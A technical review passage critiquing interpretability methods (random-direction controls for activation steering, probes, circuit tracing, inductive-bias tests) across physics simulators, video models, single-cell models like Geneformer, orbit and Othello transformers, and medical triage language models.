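Mall and colleagues' steering results lack the control they most need, a comparison with random directions. If random vectors of the same length also lower the ankylosis logit by nearly 10, the drop has nothing to do with ankylosis. The pacemaker result needs the same check, because even a random direction will have some directional part by chance.

For this control, researchers draw many random directions, add and subtract each at the same layer, tokens and strength, and calculate both parts. The concept's directional part should lie well outside the range of the random ones. With 19 random directions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. A strict correction for testing 41 findings would require 819 random directions. The extra work is limited because a single run gives the logits for every finding and the same random directions can serve all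 findings tested at that layer.

Steering with a random direction can also change a model's output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the kinds of event in generated stories, and a random direction lowered the rate of one kind by 6.58 percentage points at one strength and 7.81 at a higher one. The probe's direction still steered much better than the random one. At the higher strength, adding it raised the rate by 33.88 points relative to the random direction, and subtracting it lowered the rate by 24.88. The study used only one random direction, so it doesn't show how much the effects of random directions vary.

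A random vector can also be too weak a control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it mostly points where activations hardly vary, so the network may barely respond to it. Raj therefore added a direction calculated in the usual way but from shuffled labels, and another chosen to disturb unrelated outputs as much as the real one did. In four language models, the real directions for behaviours such as flattery did substantially better than all three controls.

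A good control doesn't make up for a poor choice of output. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering directions with five random vectors of equal length in multiple-choice tests. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answer letters, about 0 when the letters were reversed, and 5.49 when the model was scored on the answers themselves. Testing only the original letters would not have shown how much the result depended on them.

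### Steering simulated flows and videos

Walrus is a transformer that predicts how physical systems such as fluids change over time. *Physics Steering* computed the difference between Walrus's mean activations on flows with vortices and on smooth flows. Adding this difference to the activations during new predictions created vortices in smooth flows, and subtracting it removed vortices.

The second result is more convincing. Walrus predicts changes from one moment to the next, so an intervention that only suppressed change would keep a smooth flow smooth, which could look like removing a vortex, but it would not create one. The same direction also increased rotation in simulations of gases and turned moving spots into spirals in a simulated chemical reaction, where fluid vortices don't exist.

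The researchers judged the pictures by eye, with no numerical score and no random-direction control. In one set of convection experiments, adding the direction and subtracting it both increased convection, much as both pushes lowered the logits in Harrison.Rad. This happened when the direction kept the spatial layout of the original flows. When the researchers averaged the direction over space, the two pushes had opposite effects. Measuring the total rotation in each predicted flow, for both signs and for random directions, would turn the demonstration into a test.

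In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) steered VideoMAE, a model trained to fill in missing parts of videos. A probe at layer 5 distinguished physically possible videos from impossible ones with 70.1% accuracy. Pushing the activations towards "impossible" flipped the classification of 25% of test videos, and pushing them towards "possible" flipped 75%.

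However, the same probe supplied the direction and classified the videos. If a probe's score is w·h + b, adding αw/‖w‖ to the activations raises the score by α‖w‖, whatever the network has learned. A large enough push therefore gives every video the same classification. The two flip rates add up to 100% because the probe had originally classified 25% of the videos as possible and 75% as impossible. Alam also found no flips when intervening at layers 6 to 11 and took this as evidence that the effect was specific to earlier layers, but the probe read layer 5, which interventions at later layers cannot change. Flips from pushes at layers 0 to 4 show that the push survives as far as layer 5, but not that the model uses the direction to judge physics. Alam compared the direction's angle with that of a random vector but never steered with the random vector.

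Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, avoided this circularity by using a separate program to track a ball in the generated videos. They studied three models that turn random noise into video over many steps. The scenes showed the ball rolling left or right. They picked 52 random starting points from which the ball normally rolled left, then pushed the activations in the probe's direction for "right" during the first quarter of the steps.

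| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolls right after a rightward push | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Ball rolls right when the prompt asks for it | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Ball rolls right after a leftward push | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ball still rolls left after a leftward push | 77% | 50% | 33% |

With 52 videos, the rates in the first row have standard errors of about 6 or 7 percentage points, so the advantage over the prompt is clear for CogVideoX and Open-Sora but less certain for Wan.

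The leftward push is a weaker control than the row of zeros suggests. The balls were already rolling left, so a push in that direction should have changed little. Yet in Open-Sora, two-thirds of the balls no longer clearly rolled left, which suggests that the push often damaged the video. Damage early in the process might also make a ball roll right by chance. Pushing in a random direction with the same strength would show how often this happens. These results are still the best evidence of use among the three physics studies, because the outcome was a specific, independently measured change in the output.

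Kneifl and colleagues could steer the models only when they gave each token its own vector. The ball occupies a few of a video's many tokens, and in one comparison, averaging over tokens kept only about 3% of the signal. Adding the same average vector everywhere either had little effect or smeared the video before the ball changed direction. Harrison.Rad's developers also added one vector to every token, which may have contributed to the disruption in that model. Kneifl and colleagues' models responded to an encoding of direction only when the intervention matched its layout, so a null result from steering is weak evidence.

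### Unnatural activations and side effects

An intervention can push activations to values that no real input produces, and the output may then have little to do with how the network normally works. To check for this, researchers can compare the edited activations with natural ones, for example by testing whether their lengths and their distances from the nearest natural activations are typical. In *Physics Steering*, forcing a vortex into a flow that was far from forming one took a strong push, which also made the velocity and pressure unphysical. Flows already close to forming a vortex needed only a small push, and the results looked much more realistic.

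Side effects are harder to avoid because concept directions overlap. In Harrison.Rad, the directions for a central venous catheter and an endotracheal tube have a cosine similarity of 0.75, so a push along one also moves the activations three-quarters as far along the other. Fracture and spondylosis (wear of the spine) have a similarity of −0.76, so adding fracture also subtracts spondylosis. These side effects violate the "and nothing else" part of the definition of use. One remedy is to remove the overlap with related concepts from the direction before steering. Another is to measure the effect on every related finding and count a shift in "fracture" only if it is clearly larger than the others.

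To check for wider damage, Raj limited how much steering could reduce accuracy on three general tests. For each behaviour, Raj chose the settings with the strongest effect within the limit, then tested the same settings on new data. Only 37.5% of the chosen settings kept their effect and stayed within the limit when it was 1 percentage point, compared with 72.7% when it was 3 points. Some settings that passed still harmed abilities outside the three tests, so the tests for a medical or scientific model should include other tasks from the same field.

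### Hidden use and false use

A concept can look unused when more than one activation represents it. Suppose two activations, a and b, both equal 1 when a chess position contains a pin, and the network's output is the larger of the two. In such a position, setting either activation to zero leaves the output at 1, because the other still equals 1. Setting both to zero lowers the output to 0, which shows that the network uses the pin.

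In a transformer, a second copy of the ablated information may be at another position in the sequence, and a later layer can bring it back through attention. If an ablation has no effect, researchers should therefore repeat it on groups of features, and erase the concept at every position and in several successive layers. Each extra removal makes damage to the network more likely, so the random control must remove equally more. If the ablation still has no effect, researchers can at least report which copies they removed.

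Swaps can produce the opposite error. Suppose that activation u is 1 when there is a pin and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. The output is the player's lead in pawns plus another activation, w, which is 0 for every real position, so a real pin has no effect on the output.

Suppose researchers search for a direction along which swapping changes the output, and find (1, 1)/√2. They take the value along this direction from a position with a pin, where (u, w) is (1, 0), and put it into a position without one, where (u, w) is (0, 0). The result is (½, ½), and the output rises by half a pawn. This rise happens because the swap changes w from 0 to ½, whereas a real pin leaves w at 0. The network still appears to use pins, because a chess player would expect a pin to have this kind of effect.

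Swapping the whole layer between two positions that differ only in the pin exposes the error, because it changes (0, 0) to (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. If swapping one direction changes the output but swapping the whole layer does not, the one-direction result is suspect. The value w = ½ is another warning sign, since it never occurs naturally. The risk is greatest when researchers choose the direction for its effect on the output, because a flexible search will favour inactive routes like this one. They should test the chosen direction on new pairs and also run the same search on an untrained network, since the false effect here would appear in every pair.

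## Testing whether the network applies the domain's laws to new cases

A network can encode every quantity in a law, use each of them, and still not follow the law. Suppose a network computes the gravitational force between two bodies as m₁m₂(3 − 2r), while Newton's law, in suitable units, gives m₁m₂/r². For two unit masses at a distance of 1.05, the formulas give 0.90 and 0.91. A probe would find the masses and the distance, and a small push along the distance direction would change the output roughly as Newton's law predicts. But at a distance of 2, the network outputs −1, a repulsive force, while the true force is an attraction of 0.25.

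Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, separated knowledge of the state from knowledge of the law. They gave a planning program the task of swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. The program received the exact positions and velocities, but the researchers added noise to the rule it used to predict the next state. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the planner performed worse. Trained agents can have a similar gap. TD-MPC2, an agent that learns to predict the effects of its actions, solved this task from images although its internal predictions were almost useless. When the researchers removed the parts trained on reward and planned with the predictions alone, performance dropped sharply.

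Researchers have two main ways to test whether a network applies a law. They can train the network on a few examples of a new task and see how it extrapolates, or compare its internal responses with the results of real experiments.

### The inductive bias probe

A small dataset never settles how to extrapolate from it, so every learner has to favour some continuations over others. This preference is its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network that has learned a domain's laws should favour functions of the quantities in those laws. Their inductive bias probe trains no classifier on frozen activations, despite its name. It retrains the network and looks only at its outputs:

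1. Define the state that the domain's rules assign to each input. In the board game Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.
2. Make 100 datasets of 100 examples in which the answer depends only on the state. For Othello, each board gets a random label of 0 or 1, and all move lists that lead to the same board share its label.
3. Train a separate copy of the pretrained network on each dataset.
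4. Run all the copies on the same held-out inputs.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

Nobody can score these predictions for accuracy, because the random label of one board says nothing about the label of another. Vafa and colleagues instead calculate two scores:

R-IB = share of same-state pairs that get the same prediction

D-IB = 1 − share of different-state pairs that get the same prediction

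In this invented example, the first two inputs lead to board A and the other two to board B.

| Copy | Labels of A and B | Input 1 (A) | Input 2 (A) | Input 3 (B) | Input 4 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Same-board pairs agree in six of eight comparisons, so R-IB is 0.75. Different-board pairs differ in four of 16, so D-IB is 0.25. A network that followed the board perfectly would score 1 on R-IB and 0.5 on D-IB, because two different boards get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network needs to do well on both, since one that predicts the label 0 for every input gets a perfect R-IB.

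### Planetary orbits

For the orbit model, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Each of the 100 copies learned a different linear function of these quantities. Vafa and colleagues then measured how far apart the copies' predictions were for each pair of inputs, and compared this distance with the one for an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The two distances would match if the network extrapolated from the state, but they didn't. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

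Next, they trained the network to predict force. On orbits from our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the predicted arrows at the other points were poor. They also trained it on the size of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the predictions. For one sample of systems, the search returned

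F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't contain the distance at all. Neither do two of the other four formulas. The same search on the oracle's predictions recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The evidence that the network doesn't use Newton's law is stronger than the evidence that it uses these other laws. A formula search returns its best candidate even when nothing fits well, so noisy predictions could also yield a different formula for each sample. Testing each formula on a new sample would show whether it describes the network.

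The oracle also had an advantage because it received the masses. A planet with a hundred-thousandth of its star's mass, orbiting at 10 AU (ten times the Earth's distance from the sun), moves the star by only 0.0001 AU. The network's coordinates come in bins about 0.014 AU wide, so no network could work out the planet's mass, and therefore the size of the force, from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from each test orbit in the training data.

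Missing information about the masses does not seem to explain the failure, for two reasons. For the force arrows, the researchers scaled the largest force in each orbit to 1, which cancels the masses. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion reveals both masses. Symbolic regression then gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still not Newton's law.

### Othello boards and legal moves

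Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to five kinds of network trained on Othello. About 90% or more of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. The table compares each pretrained network with one of the same design trained from scratch on the small datasets.

| Network | R-IB, from scratch | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, from scratch | D-IB, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
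| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Pretraining made four of the five networks treat identical boards more alike, but it made all five worse at telling different boards apart. This is probably because predicting a legal move doesn't require knowing the whole board. Different boards often allow the same moves, and every network's predictions were more similar for such boards than for boards with different legal moves. A Mamba network trained to output the board often produced one with some squares wrong but exactly the right set of legal moves.

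Results were better for a simpler problem, in which the network tracks a position on a short line as it changes with each step left or right. Scores were high with two possible positions and fell as the number of positions rose to five.

Vafa and colleagues also report that the scores correlated strongly with how well the networks learned new Othello tasks, such as judging which player had more tiles. But if they calculated the correlation from one network of each kind, it would have to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. They summarise the two scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB), but this ratio is 3.1 for the pretrained RNN and about 23 for the one trained from scratch, so it can't be used to measure what pretraining added.

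### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Liu and colleagues replied in 2026 that the orbit model failed because of how its designers set it up. They made three changes, each giving the network a general assumption about motion but not the law of gravity.

The first concerns space. The original network treats each of its 7,000 coordinate bins as a separate token with a random initial vector, so the vectors for neighbouring bins start out no more alike than those for distant bins. In the trained network, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. If every bin counts equally, that is a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. The network's predictions are far more precise, so it must hold finer information in some other form. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by supplying coordinates as numbers instead of tokens.

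With plain numbers, small errors grew as the network fed its predictions back into itself. Adding noise to the past positions during training taught it to correct these errors, and it then predicted orbits better than networks that used bins.

With these two changes, the network still encoded the geometry of the ellipse better than the force. Only the third change, which limited the network to the planet's last two positions, made the force almost perfectly readable. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law because they give the planet's location and velocity.

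This reply shows that transformers can avoid the original failure with different design choices, but it doesn't show that the new network applies Newton's law to new tasks. Liu and colleagues measured what linear probes could read from the network. They didn't measure how it extrapolates or repeat the inductive bias probe. Their orbits were also simpler because the time step and the star's gravitational strength were the same in every system, so the force depended only on the planet's position.

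Good predictions may also account for much of the probe's success. For short time steps Δt,

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position)/Δt²

This formula is linear, so a linear probe could approximate the force in any network that stores its two input positions and predicts the next position well. The approximation is poor close to the star, where the planet turns sharply within a single step. Fitting the same probe to the two input positions and the true next position would show how much of the R² this approximation explains.

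Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the law itself in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained several orbit models, gave each one 25 true forces per orbit, and tested the direction of its predicted forces at 424 other points. Their score was the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, averaged over 16 orbits. A model whose predicted forces always pointed at the star would score 1. The basic model scored 0.337, and the best version scored 0.544, which is what a constant error of 57 degrees would give.

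Doubling the star's mass without retraining lowered the best version's score to 0.413. A network that applied Newton's law would have kept its score, because the force still points at the star. These results come from one pretraining run, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. In a separate test, adding a second planet disrupted the forecast, even though it had no influence on the first.

### Biological knowledge in Geneformer and scGPT

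In biology, the laws are often causal. For example, silencing a transcription factor should change the expression of the genes it controls. A model trained only on undisturbed cells could learn which genes' expression levels rise and fall together (co-expression) without learning which genes control which.

Kendiukhov looked for both kinds of knowledge in about 107,000 sparse-autoencoder features from Geneformer and scGPT. In Geneformer, 52% of the features were annotated, compared with 31% in scGPT. These percentages don't establish which model represents more biology, because the two sets of features differed in size and came from different cells. The annotated features included some for DNA replication, immune signalling and cell division. In each layer of Geneformer, features that tended to be active together formed 6 to 12 groups, many of which corresponded to broad functions such as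 metabolism.

To test whether Geneformer uses these features, Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-annotated ones at layer 11 and calculated

specificity = |average change in output at the feature's annotated genes| / |average change at other genes|

The median ratio was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features had ratios above 2. The highest was 114.5, for a feature linked to cell differentiation. These features clearly affect the output, but the ratios are weaker evidence than they seem that the network uses biological knowledge. Each feature's annotation comes from its top 20 genes, and switching the feature off mainly changes the activations at those genes, so the effect there would probably be larger whatever the feature's direction represents. A fairer control would subtract a random direction with the same strength at the same genes.

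In scGPT, the median specificity was 0.98 and no feature exceeded 2. Kendiukhov suspects this is because the original activity values were missing, so every gene received a value of 1. *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Zhang, Yang and Li replaced the values of all detected genes with a constant, and scGPT's representations remained almost as useful for identifying cell types. However, they retrained the classifier on the constant inputs, whereas Kendiukhov's features came from normal inputs.

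The main test of regulatory knowledge used cells in which experimenters had silenced a single gene. Kendiukhov ran 20 cells for each of 100 silenced genes through Geneformer and compared their features with those of untreated cells. Silencing changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes. For the 48 transcription factors among them, Kendiukhov then checked whether the genes behind the changed features included the factor's known targets more often than chance would predict, and found that they did for only three factors.

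With a second autoencoder, trained on immune, kidney and lung cells as well as the original leukaemia cells, the number of factors that passed rose from three to five. That was the best result from four layers, and the others gave zero, four and one. None of the original three factors passed the new test at the same layer. If each of the 48 factors faced one test at the 5% level, about 2.4 would pass by chance, so neither result is good evidence of any regulatory knowledge.

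### Tracing effects from feature to feature

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) traced how features affect later layers by switching off a feature, running the rest of the model, and comparing every later feature with its value in a normal run. The method records a link if the average change is more than half a standard deviation and has the same sign in over 70% of cells. This produced 96,892 links across both models.

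Some links resemble known biology. For example, switching off a DNA-repair feature in Geneformer's first layer weakened a feature for the response to DNA damage in the next layer. In the main Geneformer experiment, 52.9% of the links between annotated features connected features that shared at least one annotation. Interpreting that figure requires a comparison with random pairs of annotated features, because the source features were selected for having many annotations and some pairs shared more than 100.

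Kendiukhov turned the links into predictions about genes by pairing the top genes of each link's first feature with those of its second. The predictions covered 282,250 gene pairs across 599 genes that experimenters had silenced. They matched the direction of the measured change 56.4% of the time, and the correlation between the predicted and measured sizes of the change was 0.038. For 36 of the 599 genes, the predicted targets were significantly more likely to respond than other genes, but about 30 would pass this uncorrected test by chance.

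The 56.4% agreement could occur even if the predictions contained no information about regulation. Switching off a feature weakened the later feature in 65% to 89% of links, depending on the experiment. If 80% of the predictions and 60% of the measured changes were decreases, predictions unrelated to the measurements would agree with them 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). Shuffling the predictions among gene pairs would show the actual rate of chance agreement.

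### Other explanations for the null result

Kendiukhov concludes that the bottleneck is Geneformer itself, because training the autoencoder on more tissues barely helped, but this result rules out fewer other explanations than it appears to.

The two autoencoders had the same number of features and differed only in the cells they were trained on. Both may omit regulatory information, since the first accounts for only about 82% of the variation in activations at layer 11. The choice of autoencoder can also change what researchers conclude about the same model. In the circuit-tracing study, training the autoencoder on more tissues raised the share of links with a common annotation from 52.9% to 68.8%, while running different cells through the model barely changed it. A probe trained on known factor–target pairs and tested on new factors would not need an autoencoder.

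Duplicate features may also hide the network's use of domain knowledge, as in the earlier example of two activations that both record a pin. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) traced every active feature at one layer of a single-cell model and found a lot of this duplication.

The multi-tissue control changed the cells used to train the autoencoder, but the silencing experiments still used the leukaemia line. A factor may control a gene in kidney cells but not in leukaemia cells. Ruling this out would require silencing factors in several cell types.

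The perturbation data include only twenty cells per gene, and the database of known targets is incomplete. Neither problem can explain the circuit-tracing study's poor results, because it used about 640,000 cells and compared its predictions with measured responses instead of the database. But those responses were measured after the cells had time to adjust, so they mix a factor's direct effects with later ones. The test should also report how many of the 48 factors visibly affect their known targets in the raw measurements, since that limits how many the model could be expected to recover. If only six do, finding three in the model would be a respectable result.

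A more basic problem is that the atlas test gives Geneformer the silenced cell as input. Any changes in a factor's targets are already in that input, so the model doesn't need to predict them. A model that just passed its input along could score 48 out of 48. The circuit-tracing test is better in this respect because it starts from untreated cells, but it relies on crude gene lists to turn features into predictions.

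A model trained to predict hidden gene values may learn little about which genes control which, because it can evidently do much of the task without that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on this task, then approximated its outputs using a constant for each gene and three numbers for each cell. This formula accounted for 80% of the variation in the transformer's predictions beyond the average for each dataset. The most important of the three numbers tracked how many genes the measurement had detected. In scGPT, cell type mattered more, and the three numbers explained less.

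Together, the experiments give no good evidence that Geneformer applies regulatory rules. They provide much less information about scGPT, which the atlas did not test on silenced cells. They don't establish that either model lacks knowledge of these rules.

### What would show that a network uses a law

The most direct test repeats the swaps described earlier across a wide range of values. Doubling the encoded distance should cut the predicted gravitational force to a quarter, and doubling a mass should double the force at every distance. The network described at the start of this section would pass for small changes but fail once the distance doubled. The range should include values for which rival formulas give different results, and the same formula should fit new systems without adjustment.

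Testing whether a network applies laws of motion requires checking more than one predicted step. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) describes a suitable design with two objects moving in a simulated arena. The researchers change one object's velocity in the model's hidden state, then let the model run without further observations. They also run the simulator from the same altered velocity to get the exact path the object should follow. The second object is a useful check because its path should stay the same unless the two collide.

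Checking whether a forecast conserves the quantities it should is a helpful additional test but a poor substitute for measuring its accuracy, because, as Christou and colleagues point out, a forecast can keep energy constant at the wrong value. In one of their comparisons, adding information about the bodies' relative motion cut the average squared error in position from 0.203 to 0.063 AU², but the drift in angular momentum, which should stay constant, rose from 0.454 to 0.608.

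For gene regulation, researchers could start with an untreated cell, lower only one transcription factor's level in the model's input, and compare the predicted changes with measurements from cells where that factor was silenced. The factors must be new to the model, and its predictions should be more accurate than those based on co-expression or on the average response to silencing other genes. Testing the direction of control is more stringent because co-expression is symmetric. If factor A controls gene B and there is no feedback, the model should predict that lowering A changes B but lowering B does not change A.

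Both kinds of test need a positive control. Researchers could simulate cells with a known set of regulatory links, train one model on undisturbed cells and another on cells with silenced genes, and check that each test detects the links when a model has learned them. A null result from Geneformer would be much more informative if the same procedure had first succeeded on the simulated cells.

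## Comparing what the network encodes with what it outputs

Researchers compare a probe's score with the score of a language model's answers to measure how much of what the model encodes is missing from those answers. The comparison is easy to get wrong because the two scores often use different measures and thresholds. The probe also learns from labelled examples, while the model usually gets only a prompt.

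### Making the scores comparable

Suppose 50 of 100 patients need urgent care. A model flags 30 of these 50 and 2 of the others, while a probe flags 45 of the 50 and 20 of the others. The probe's sensitivity (recall) is 90% and the model's is 60%, but the probe's false-alarm rate, the share of negative cases it flags, is 40%, compared with 4% for the model. The probe may be no better at telling the patients apart and just have a lower threshold. A fair comparison requires scoring both on the same patients, raising the probe's threshold until its false-alarm rate is also 4%, and then comparing the sensitivities. Comparing accuracy instead doesn't solve the problem because, as *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) points out, accuracy mixes a system's ability to distinguish two classes with its bias towards one of them.

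AUROC avoids the choice of threshold, but the output then needs a graded score too. For a yes-or-no question, researchers can use the margin, which is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". If they have only the final answers, the AUROC is

(sensitivity + specificity)/2

where specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. This is often lower than the AUROC of the margin, because a bare "yes" doesn't show how close the decision was.

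Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a case where a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions much better than the model's own answers did. They asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the researchers had made the other half invalid with a single edit. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. The probe, tested on forms of argument absent from its training data, reached an AUROC of 0.964.

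The model's own margin reached 0.887. It was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it was positive in all 1,200 cases, so the model always gave the same answer. Fitting a single number, the threshold, raised accuracy to 81.0%. Four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%, mostly by shifting the margins so that about half fell below zero. On a matched measure, the probe's advantage was only 0.076, and 0.008 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

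Even these probe scores overstate how much logic the models encode. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe on the small model still scored 0.817, presumably because many spoiled conclusions sound implausible.

### A 53-point gap in medical triage

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger gap in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The researchers gave two language models 400 vignettes (short patient messages or case notes) and asked whether each contained a hazard requiring action. Physicians judged that 144 did. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911" and "same day" and counted any match as a detection.

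Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 0.451, and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign cases. A linear probe on layer 23 had an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtracted the sensitivity from the AUROC and described the result as a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

AUROC and sensitivity are different quantities, so this subtraction has no clear meaning. The formula above gives the output an AUROC of (0.451 + 0.844)/2, or 0.648, so the gap in AUROC is 0.33.

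The probe's accuracy also gives a lower bound on the gap in sensitivity. At 96.25% accuracy, the probe made 15 errors in 400 cases. Its sensitivity was at least 129/144, or 89.6%, even if all 15 were missed hazards, and its false-alarm rate was at most 5.9%, even if all 15 were false alarms. The output's false-alarm rate was much higher, at 15.6%. Allowing the probe more false alarms could only raise its sensitivity, so at the output's rate it would still detect at least 89.6% of hazards. The gap in sensitivity at the same false-alarm rate is therefore at least 44 points, so most of the reported gap did not come from comparing different measures.

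The way the program read the replies matters more. The prompt gave "contact doctor" as an example of an action, but the program's list of phrases had only "call your doctor". Another 37 of the hazards concerned privacy or keeping up with prescriptions, and a sensible reply to those might contain no urgent phrase. With a refined parser, Qwen's sensitivity rose to 0.729, and Basu and colleagues reported a remaining gap of 25 points.

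A more lenient parser can also count more false alarms. For the other model, Steerling-8B, the count rose from 78 to 85. If Qwen's false-alarm rate did not fall below 5.9%, the matched gap in sensitivity is between 17 and 27 points, by the same reasoning as before.

### How much the source of a vignette gives away

A physician wrote half of the vignettes, and the other half were real messages from patient encounters in Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The two halves had very different shares of hazards.

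| Source | Hazard | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

Consider a classifier that knows only the source and gives every physician-written vignette a higher score. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a benign case. The classifier ranks 132 × 188 = 24,816 of them correctly. It ties on 132 × 68 + 12 × 188 = 11,232 pairs, where both cases come from the same source. Its AUROC is therefore

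(24,816 + 11,232/2) / 36,864 = 0.83

without any information about medicine. A probe could easily tell the sources apart, since invented vignettes and real messages probably differ in length, style and vocabulary.

However, the source can't explain the whole result. Predicting from the source alone would misclassify the physician's 68 benign vignettes and the 12 hazards among the real messages, 80 cases in total. The probe made only 15 errors, so it got at least 65 of these right. Its accuracy on the physician-written half was at least 92.5%, while calling everything there a hazard would give 66%. The result is much weaker evidence about the real messages, because the probe could have missed all 12 hazards there and still reached its reported accuracy.

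It is also doubtful that the model had identified which cases were dangerous. At the earliest layer, the probe already had an AUROC of 0.964 and made 18 errors, only three more than at layer 23. The probe used activations averaged over the whole text, and at such an early layer these averages contain little information beyond which words occur. A classifier trained on about 320 labelled examples may be able to recognise the hazards easily from their vocabulary. A classifier trained on word counts would test this, but the study doesn't include one.

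A probe trained and tested within a single source would show how much the mixture of sources contributed. The physician-written half has enough cases of both kinds to do this. Researchers should keep whole categories of hazard, such as obstetric emergencies, out of the training set, because the same physician may have written similar vignettes within a category. They should then compare the probe with a word-count classifier and with the model's replies on the same test cases.

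Under the original parser, the model detected 47% of hazards in this half and raised false alarms on 32% of benign cases. That gives an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.65 for the pooled data, so pooling the sources inflated the scores of both the output and the probe. The real messages contain too few hazards for a separate test.

### Four attempts to correct the answers

Basu and colleagues also tried to make the models' outputs reflect the information that the probe had found. In Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, they changed the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of hazard. In Qwen, they increased the activations of 20 sparse autoencoder features, and in two further experiments they added the average difference between the activations for detected and missed hazards. The table shows how many of the previously missed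 hazards the model detected after each change, and how many of the previously detected ones it missed.

| Intervention | Misses corrected | Detections lost | Random control: corrected, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
| Sparse features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
| Difference added at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None |
| Difference added at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7, 7 |
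| Difference added at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | None at this strength |

Steering through the concepts clearly failed. The best original setting turned the hazard concepts off, which should have made detection worse, and steering random concepts worked about as well. The baseline answers were randomly sampled, so some verdicts would probably have changed without any intervention. Running the unmodified model twice would show how many change by chance.

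The last two methods give the most encouraging results, and they are nearly the same, since both add a difference of means to the final token, at adjacent layers. At strength 5, adding the layer 23 direction gained 10 detections overall, while adding a random direction lost 6. But the researchers calculated the direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, so the gain may shrink on new cases. The counts also exclude the 256 benign cases. If the added direction only lowered the model's threshold for flagging a hazard, it would correct misses but also raise the false-alarm rate, without making the model better at distinguishing hazards from benign cases.

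The sparse autoencoder's null result is weak evidence about how a better autoencoder would perform. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on 62,662 tokens from the same 400 vignettes, fewer than four tokens for each of its 16,384 features, whereas Heap and colleagues used 100 million. About 1,455 features were active on an average token, so the 20 that Basu and colleagues raised were a small part of the reconstruction. As many as 3,695 features differed significantly between hazards and benign cases, but a feature for the physician's writing style would pass that test too.

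It is also odd that nothing changed, because the method replaces a layer's activations with an imperfect reconstruction, which would normally flip a few verdicts by itself. A random push at strength 1 flipped 14 verdicts. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but the edit may instead have failed to reach the model.

A positive control can rule out a failure of this kind. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, checked that the steering code could change how a model refuses requests, then tried 29 steering set-ups on medical exam questions. None reliably improved accuracy on the full test of 1,273 questions. Liu targeted errors in which the model reasons its way to a wrong answer on a question it usually answers correctly. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, but always guessing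 the more common class would give 66.7%, so there was little signal to steer with. A small network trained to edit the activations did raise accuracy by 2.8 points.

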